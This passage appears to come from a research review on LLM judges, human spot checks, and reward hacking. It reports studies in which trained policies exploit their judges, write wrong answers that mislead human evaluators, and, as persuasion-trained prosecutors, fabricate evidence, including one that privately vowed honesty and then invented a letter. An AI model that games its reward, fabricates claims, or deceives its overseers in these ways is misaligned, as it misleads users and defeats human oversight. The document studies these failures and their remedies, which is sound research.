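Here N is the total number of judged answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. If ρ² is 0.4, 50 human labels among 1,000 answers are worth about 81 labels. Gretz and colleagues' argument-quality scorer had a correlation of 0.52 with its crowd labels, so ρ² is 0.27 and the 50 labels would be worth about 67. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison.

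The correction is needed even when the judge and people mostly agree. In Arawjo's simulations, even with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers often describe as almost perfect agreement, tests on a judge's raw yes-or-no verdicts could report a difference between two equally good systems about 37 per cent of the time, when the intended rate was 5 per cent. A few disagreements can badly bias the comparison if they all favour the same system.

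Another correction works from the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these from a human-labelled sample and solves the earlier formula for the acceptance rate, which gives

EM = (p − FPR)/(1 − FPR − FNR)

If a judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, and it accepts 60 per cent of a policy's answers, then 50 per cent of all the policy's answers are right. This correction appears to save work, because a developer could measure the two error rates once and reuse them for every later version of the policy.

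### Why the labels have to be renewed

Reusing the judge's error rates is safe only if they are the same for every policy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where they clearly differed. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09, where J is 1 − FPR − FNR) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38).

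| Method | Gemma's estimated lead |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 |
| Prediction-powered, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its confidence interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. With separate labels, the estimate had the right sign but was still too high. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the judge is this poor, whichever correction one uses.

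Two versions of one policy, before and after training, can differ in the same way. At the start of the self-play experiment, the judge accepted about 65 per cent of wrong answers and nearly all the right ones. A developer who applied those rates to the final acceptance rate of 94 per cent would estimate the policy's accuracy at (0.94 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 83 per cent. The real figure was about 20 per cent. The estimate is too high because the old labels described answers that the policy no longer wrote.

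Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a routine for repeating the check. They first use a small labelled sample to learn how to predict quality from the judge's scores. For each new policy, they label a few fresh answers and test whether the predictions are still right on average. If they aren't, they recalibrate or decline to report a figure. The predictions passed this test for three new policies but failed for a fourth that was deliberately unhelpful, whose true quality was on average 0.31 lower than predicted. However, GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's labels would have been good enough.

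Recalibrating a judge for a new task can take only a few labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested a certificate meant to warn when the calibration of a judge's stated probabilities would not carry over to a new task, using 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task. The certificate was valid but too weak to be of much use, and it was more helpful to use 16 labels from the new task to recalibrate the judge directly.

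### Where to aim the checks

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but most of the checkers' time goes to ordinary answers. A developer can find exploits sooner by checking answers that judges disagree on, answers that score highest, or answers with habits that have recently become common. The highest-scoring answers deserve particular attention because training will reinforce them.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) shows both the use and the limits of having people check selected cases. It measures how often AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, and two LLM judges decide whether the agent cheated in each run. The judges agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. People then reviewed 31 runs, chosen mainly because they were difficult or the judges had disagreed. In the 25 cases with clear verdicts, each judge matched the human label 19 times (76 per cent). In 5 of the 23 cases where the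 judges agreed, the human verdict was different, so checking only the runs where the judges disagreed would have missed these errors. Because the cases were unusually hard, *BAITBENCH* does not treat the 76 per cent as an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy.

A developer can get both benefits by sampling the two groups at different rates and weighting each group's error rate by its share of all answers. Suppose two judges disagree on 100 answers out of 1,000. People check 50 of those and find 20 errors, then check 50 of the other 900 and find 2. The weighted estimate of the error rate is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 7.6 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if the two samples are simply pooled.

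A developer can't test the judge with the same labels they used to repair it. Arawjo warns that this also applies to informal repairs, such as reading through the disagreements and adjusting the prompt, because the judge then looks better on the checked answers than on the rest.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers after training

The main evidence against spot checks comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. RLHF usually means training the model against a reward model that has learned from people's ratings.

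They used two tasks. In reading comprehension, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average. Both policies had 7 billion parameters.

The team trained policies with three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, which Khan and colleagues had collected.
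- A general reward model, also for reading, learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They reviewed 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

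| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All verdicts that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of answers that people accepted rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share that were correct hardly changed. To measure how often people accepted wrong answers, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The rise in that rate therefore reflects more convincing mistakes rather than a larger number of them.

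A spot check can't detect this rise in the miss rate. If 60 per cent of the programs were wrong both before and after training, checkers like these would have identified 42 per cent of all programs as wrong before training and 31 per cent after it. The policy would seem to have improved by 11 points even though its error rate hadn't changed.

The evaluators were still careful. Readers used their full three minutes each time, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the answers had changed. The reading policy had always invented evidence, but after training the invented evidence was more relevant and the arguments were no longer self-contradictory. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained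 policy's program for the same problem had passed 58 per cent, but its clearer layout revealed the mistake.

As a control, the team trained policies with a reward for true correctness, using the known answers or the full set of tests. People then reviewed 160 of the 250 questions. The policies became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than under the imperfect rewards, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the larger rise. On the reading task, the control policy's arguments were often unconvincing even when its answers were right, because it had not been rewarded for explaining them well.

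Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples may be misled just as their evaluators were.

### Problems with the reading experiment

Other researchers who later tried to build on this work found serious problems in its code. During training, neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, and the policy received only a short opening stretch of it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the text needed to settle the question. The policy therefore usually had no way to work out the right answer, and neither reward model could have identified it, so the policy could only learn to sound right.

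The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer Llama model that could read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from about half to around 70 per cent, and the judge's score rose too. They then shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. The choice of model or prompt also mattered, which suggests the effect is fragile.

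Their re-examination covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The critics had not tested how much this mattered, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. The original team replied that cutting long texts is common practice, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate hurried people who can't check a long article.

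The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it does not undermine the human measurements. Human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the trained policies, and a developer relying on similar checks would have been misled, whatever had gone wrong in the code. The programming result also holds for now, though there is some doubt about its size.

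The flaw in the reading experiment may even be realistic for judges of arguments. Hu's prompted judge had no sources to check, and a scorer trained on crowd ratings is given only the argument. A policy trained against either gets the same reward for an invented figure as for a real one if both look plausible.

The time limit is a better reason for hope. The evaluators had three minutes to judge passages of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could do the task, but not in three minutes. Spot checks can be slow because there are few of them. At 20 minutes each, 200 checks take about 67 hours, which costs little compared with training a large model.

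### Later studies of people checking AI answers

Time may not be enough if checkers never learn when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the third experiment, the model used the last discussion to argue for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent.

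Some students first had four discussions in which the model was wrong every time. Of those who saw the correct answer after each discussion, 21 per cent gave in to the model at the end, compared with 48 per cent of those who did not see it. The second group did no better than students for whom the model had been right all four times, 38 per cent of whom gave in. The students could learn that a source was unreliable, but only by seeing the correct answers.

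Most spot checkers work without such feedback. A developer could supply it by mixing in answers already known to be right or wrong and telling the checkers how they did. The developer could use the same answers to estimate the miss rate.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help as well. In the first two experiments, students first discussed a question they felt sure about. The model persuaded them 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent of the time when it argued for a falsehood. In the last discussion, on questions where students were unsure, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But a live adviser that answers objections is harder to resist than a fixed text, so people reviewing written answers may do better than these students.

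What checkers read alongside an answer also affects their verdicts. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people AI answers to exam questions that most participants could not solve. Half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
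| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. Judging by their own figures, that is too harsh, because one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Still, only two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people per condition, the 11-point difference between the two kinds of explanation could well be chance, but it fits the finding that people judge better after a debate than after hearing a single advocate.

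Training can also make explanations more useful to checkers, at least on a task where the researchers know the right answer for every text. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50.2 per cent of the time with the text alone and 63.8 per cent with explanations from a model whose training drew on real human decisions. The best alternative, a model that learned from simulated decisions, got them to 55.2 per cent.

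### What would show that spot checks are enough

The most direct test would be to train a policy hard against a judge on a task with known answers, and to hide those answers from everyone involved in the training. At regular intervals, checkers would review a random sample of the policy's answers, with as much time as a developer could realistically pay for. If their estimates stayed close to the true accuracy after the judge's score had diverged from it, that would be strong evidence that spot checks work. Wen and colleagues compared results only before and after training, and allowed only one time limit for each task.

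For this view to hold, the share of wrong answers that checkers miss would have to stay level as the policy trained. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 per cent would require about 160 wrong answers at each of two stages of training. If the share rose when checkers had three minutes per answer but not when they had thirty, developers would know how long a reliable check takes.

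A second version should let the checks influence the training, because developers will act on the results. They may retrain the judge on the new labels or keep the version of the policy that the checkers liked best. Either choice puts some optimisation pressure on the checkers, so checks that work while nobody acts on them could fail once they help decide which policy is kept.

For arguments without an answer key, researchers could plant flaws in sound arguments and count how many the checkers find. But planted flaws may be easier to catch than flaws a model learns in training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on flawed programs from the team's own trained model. A fair test would need flaws that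 arose in training and that slower, better-informed reviewers had confirmed.

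## Does training for persuasion make arguments less accurate?

Training models to persuade has usually made their political arguments less accurate, which suggests that arguing to win doesn't favour the truth. Such arguments can't be marked right or wrong as a whole, but fact-checkers can check many of the claims in them, so researchers have been able to measure accuracy. The size of the drop seems to depend on how intensively the model was trained to persuade and how many facts it had available to use.

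### How a persuasiveness reward model works

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 77,000 adults in the UK took part in three experiments, and most of them talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

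Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to create a reward model, which predicted how far a participant's belief would move, given the conversation so far. Nothing in its training rewarded accuracy. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

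The method used best-of-N selection at every turn, with mild optimisation pressure. Choosing one reply from 12 gives a KL divergence of about 1.6, compared with about 10 for the 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues used.

### A small loss of accuracy

With two open-weight Llama models, selecting replies this way added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Separately fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but had no clear effect on persuasion (0.26 points). The models may have become more accurate because they were imitating GPT-4o, which wrote many of those conversations.

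Fine-tuning on other data can make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of claims and persuasive arguments increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations. Further preference training did not increase the effect.

The reward model helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 much less, adding 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, so choosing among them made less difference.

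Accuracy fell much further when the team simply told models to argue with facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight prompts they tried. Under this prompt, 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other prompts. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so we can't attribute this drop to training for persuasion.

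A version of GPT-4o with web search checked the more than 466,000 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The scores are a good measure of whether individual claims are true, but not of whether an argument is sound, so the speed-camera argument would get the top score.

### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

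The loss of accuracy has two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better, in which case selecting for persuasion would select for falsehood. Or persuasive replies may contain more claims, with the additional ones less reliable. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material.

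Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions. That is about 6.8 inaccurate claims per conversation compared with 0.9, so roughly 35 per cent of the additional claims were inaccurate. The comparison is rough because the most persuasive conditions also used different models.

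Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehood itself persuades by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt. Its measured persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that lies persuade better, because the model made few additional inaccurate claims. If each conversation contained ten claims, the increase would be one more inaccurate claim in every four conversations.

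The team also compared all the conditions in each experiment. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. With the total fixed, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. If this doesn't change how persuasive the argument is, false claims persuade as well as true ones, and a reward for persuasion does not penalize a policy for making them.

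The number of claims also does not explain most of the reward model's effect on persuasion. Using the model to select replies added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, or 15 per cent. The rest must have come from something else in the replies, which the study does not identify.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since a model arguing for a false one has few true facts to use. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a theory they were unsure about and prompted GPT-4o to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of the model without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The sizes of these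 two effects did not differ significantly. In fact-checking, 26.5 per cent of the model's claims for the theories were rated clearly false, compared with 11.8 per cent of its claims against them.

Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. This may be partly because they had picked theories they already found somewhat credible. Even so, an argument-quality scorer trained on these ratings would learn to score the less accurate side higher.

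When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracies dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them stayed about the same, at 11 points. Clearly false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent of those it made for the conspiracies. This suggests that some of the original effect came from false claims, although the instruction may also have changed the model's arguments in other ways.

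These results are consistent with each other if false claims help a model mainly when true ones are scarce. A position on taxes or immigration usually has plenty of facts in its favour, so a model gains little by inventing more. It has more to gain when it is defending a false theory or has already used its best evidence.

### Prosecutors who invented evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a policy much harder. It played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. For each trial, the researchers gave it a fixed, numbered list of evidence so they could identify anything it made up. They used 1,121 trials for training and 100 for testing.

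A larger model played the juror. The prosecutor made three speeches, and after each one the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. Reinforcement learning then maximised

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start, μ₃ is its belief after the third speech, and f is a score for following the required format. The juror started at 0.5 or, in a "stubborn" version, at 0.1.

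After 100 training steps, the prosecutors could convince even the stubborn juror almost completely. The average shift in the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion, out of a possible 0.9. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In its second speech, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist in 1913, when the latest trials in the collection took place.

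The set-up made lying unusually easy. The juror could not see the list of evidence and was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but its reward did not depend on honesty. The experiment therefore shows how far fabrication can go when nothing opposes it, but it does not measure how common fabrication would be against a more sceptical judge.

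The policies also fabricated more when persuading a buyer to view a house or a patient to take nutrition advice, though neither task was part of the training. For the larger policy, fabrications in these tasks more than doubled.

To find out what the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues used a list of 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they classed as legitimate and 11 as illegitimate. In 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, they measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the trial, the model and the prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, giving false information and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly linked to success. Logical appeals and anchoring (setting a reference point early) were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so honest ways of winning were available, but the reward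 did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

### Did the prosecutors know they were fabricating?

A model that makes a false claim might know that the claim isn't in the evidence, or it might mistake its own invention for part of the record. To distinguish these cases, the team collected 100 fabricated claims from each policy before training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked all three versions of the policy whether each claim was true. Sometimes they asked directly, with the evidence in view. At other times they returned the policy to the point in the trial just before the claim and had the judge interrupt to ask.

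Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests they had become more blatant. But the trained policies were worse than the untrained ones at recognising the same fabrications, and all versions did worse in the middle of a trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is deception and some is a failure to notice that a claim has no support.

The mid-trial results are hard to interpret because a policy trained to win might call a claim true to help its case, even though it was prompted to answer truthfully. The direct question partly avoids this problem, and errors on it also increased with training.

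### What the remedies cost

The remedy depends on why prosecutors fabricate. Training them to recognise unsupported claims should help if they fabricate because they can't, but if they do it because doing so is rewarded, the reward has to change. Wei and colleagues tried both approaches, along with two ways of teaching honest persuasion before reinforcement learning began.

The mildest remedy was guidance in the prompt, which defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 illegitimate ones. The team also fine-tuned some policies on 614 conversations in which an LLM judge had found no illegitimate strategy. These conversations came either from the policy's own starting model or from GPT-5.4-mini. The strongest remedy was a penalty during reinforcement learning, which subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each illegitimate strategy the judge found.

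| Remedy | Fall in illegitimate strategies, 4B and 8B policies | Rise in belief shift, 4B and 8B policies |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, before reinforcement learning | 6% and 14% | – |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples, before reinforcement learning | 19% and 27% | – |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples, before reinforcement learning | 45% and 16% | – |
| Guidance and a penalty, after 200 steps | 57% and 55% | 27% and 26% |
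| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and a penalty, after 200 steps | 72% and 61% | 31% and 49% |

Despite guidance and clean examples, the policies soon went back to illegitimate strategies once training rewarded belief shift alone. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. In one trial, a prosecutor wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented an invented letter with an exact date.

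The penalty worked much better, but it made the policies considerably less persuasive. Training without it had raised the belief shift by 76 per cent for the smaller policy and 132 per cent for the larger one. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's examples reduced the loss of persuasiveness, particularly for the larger policy, probably because the examples gave it honest methods to build on.

The penalty had such an effect because it was large. An illegitimate strategy is worth using only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3, and the stubborn juror's belief can move by only 0.9 in total. But the penalty was the same for one fabricated claim as for six, so a prosecutor that had already invented one could invent more without any further penalty. This may be one reason why penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced distortion of the facts. Penalizing each false claim would fix this,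 but Wei and colleagues did not try it.

The LLM judge that set the penalties was the same model that played the juror, and it also produced the figures in the table, so some of the apparent improvement could come from policies learning to hide illegitimate strategies from it. People reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 conversations, some of them from policies trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts (kappa 0.81). However, they saw the verdicts first, which tends to raise agreement, and the penalised policies in this check were only halfway through their training.

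Extra training made the policies almost perfect at telling fabricated evidence from real, but they still used illegitimate strategies about as often as before. The penalty reduced those strategies without making the policies noticeably better at detection. Prosecutors therefore seem to have fabricated evidence mainly because doing so was rewarded, even if they did not always recognise what they were doing.

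Honest persuasion can still succeed when the evidence is good. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a policy trained with guidance, clean examples and the penalty relied on the real evidence, including the fact that a constable found the clothes under a bed. After two speeches, the stubborn juror's belief in the men's guilt rose from 0.1 to 0.82. This is only one case, though, and the researchers chose it as an illustration.

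### From simulated audiences to real people

A model juror may reward things that would not persuade a person. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed only slightly with people about which replies change minds. Models also give up correct beliefs easily, according to Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*. A policy trained to persuade such a juror could learn to fabricate even if fabrication would do little to persuade people.

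*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a training method that probes a simulated listener's belief during the conversation and turns changes in that belief into rewards. This produced more persuasive policies than rewarding only the final outcome, and the skill carried over to listener models not used in training. That makes it more important to know whether policies trained this way also persuade people.

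In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. They then tested one of the models on people. For the simulated audience, GPT-4o-mini played twenty characters who compared two versions of each message, and training taught the model to write more like the version most characters preferred. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. The prompts included an instruction to be truthful. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for false or misleading content.

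| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the changes are small. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, the largest rise in the table, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a serious increase, but disinformation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by only about four pitches. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness doesn't always reduce accuracy.

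The false details were often minor. A pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the news article had said at least 78.

El and Zou tested people's preferences in only one setting, where people chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This is close to the trained model's win rate with the simulated audience. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in fewer than 3 per cent of the pitches, so most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing. This supports the view that inaccuracy is largely a by-product under mild training.

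### What would settle the question

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect on real people but used only light selection. Wei and colleagues trained much more heavily, but against a model juror that accepted any claim. The missing experiment would use reinforcement learning to train a policy against a reward model built from data on how real people's beliefs changed. At several points during training, new participants would talk with the policy, and fact-checkers would check its claims. If accuracy kept falling as the policy became more persuasive, that would be strong evidence that training for persuasion harms accuracy even without a juror that accepts any claim.

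Developers could train a second policy with the same reward minus a penalty for each false claim. If it persuaded people as well as the first, they could remove the falsehoods with little loss of persuasiveness. If it persuaded them much less, the false claims probably helped make the first policy persuasive, although a penalty may also lead a policy to omit true claims that it assigns low confidence.

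A more direct way to test whether falsehood persuades is to compare pairs of messages that are identical except that some true claims in one are false in the other. The fewer claims such a study changed, the more participants it would need. If a true claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion and a false one adds nothing, a study that changed one claim would need more than twenty times as many participants as Hackenburg and colleagues' test of fabrication to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Changing five claims would produce a difference of 1.5 points, which a test about the size of theirs could detect.

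The study should also vary how many verified facts the model is given on an issue, such as five, ten or twenty, to see when it starts to invent others. If it invents facts because it runs out of true ones, a model given twenty should fabricate much less than one given five after the same training.

Reviewers would need to check both that an argument's facts are true and that they support its conclusion. A policy that loses reward for false claims could still learn to mislead with true ones, as the speed-camera argument does.

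## Does a better judge prevent exploitation or only delay it?

A better judge usually delays exploitation and makes it milder, and sometimes keeps it from growing for a whole training run. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained three policies against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored answers without reasoning first. With larger judges, quality peaked higher and fell later, but every policy was exploiting its judge by the end.

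*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had a more encouraging result. Its judges checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. At intervals, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and the researchers calculated the share that all three rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The stronger judge's mistakes did not become more common, although it couldn't make up for anything the criteria left out.

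Whether such a judge would also hold up against a much stronger policy depends on what drives exploitation.

### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

On the *judge account*, how fast and how far a policy can exploit a judge depends on the judge's own quality. On the *gap account*, it depends on the difference in ability between judge and policy, so the same judge becomes easier to exploit as policies improve. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* supports the gap account, stating that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model this idea with chess-style ratings. In their model, an overseer's chance of success depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's, and an overseer 400 points behind succeeds about 9 per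 cent of the time.

The difference matters because developers want to judge models that are stronger than the judge. If the judge account is right, they can build one good judge and keep using it as policies improve. If the gap account is right, a judge that works today will fail against some later policy, and judges have to improve as fast as policies do.

Most experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts because they change only the judge. When the DeepMind team weakened its judge, the policy exploited it sooner, but the judge had become worse both in absolute terms and relative to the policy.

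### Crossing policies with judges

Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, published in October 2026, varied both the policy and the judge. Wang trained two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems against the same four judges, which had between 1.5 and 7 billion. Wang also paired the smaller policy with three more judges and the larger one with one more, making 12 combinations. Wang asked each judge whether the final answer was correct, without giving it a reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

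This crossed design can distinguish between the two accounts. A strong judge may have a smaller lead over the larger policy than a weaker judge has over the smaller policy. In that case, the strong judge should do worse if the gap account is right and better if the judge account is right.

Wang measured a judge's quality by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge's lead over the policy is

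gap = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

where accuracy is the share of problems the policy solves before training. The smaller policy solved 33 per cent, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 on its answers, which gives a gap of 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40.

To measure exploitation, Wang set a pass mark for each combination that let through 80 per cent of right answers before training, then tracked the false-positive rate at that mark. Judges started with different rates, so Wang converted each into a *fooled fraction*:

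h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. If the rate rises from 0.265 to 0.86, it has made about 81 per cent of its possible increase, so h is about 0.81. The *onset* is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two measurements in a row. The *depth* is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

### More acceptance without more accuracy

Wang tested 12 combinations and recorded how often the judge accepted answers in 11 of them. In all 11, the judge accepted more answers after training, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57 per cent of the smaller policy's answers at first and 91 per cent after 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The same policy's accuracy fell to 2 per cent against a 1-billion-parameter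 OLMo judge.

A developer who checked the answers written during training could have missed this, because those answers became more accurate for a while in 11 combinations. Wang examined four of these more closely and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent, writing their most probable answer more often. In one case, randomly drawn answers became 23 points more accurate, while the most probable answers improved by only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

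The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions. In the example described earlier, the larger policy's only false step was its last sum, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge, which had the highest AUC, gave the solution 0.82 out of 1. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, 54 had an arithmetic mistake like this one, while 127 had the wrong plan, for instance a missing step.

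### Depth followed the judge's quality

Across the 12 combinations, better judges were exploited less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between gap and depth was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

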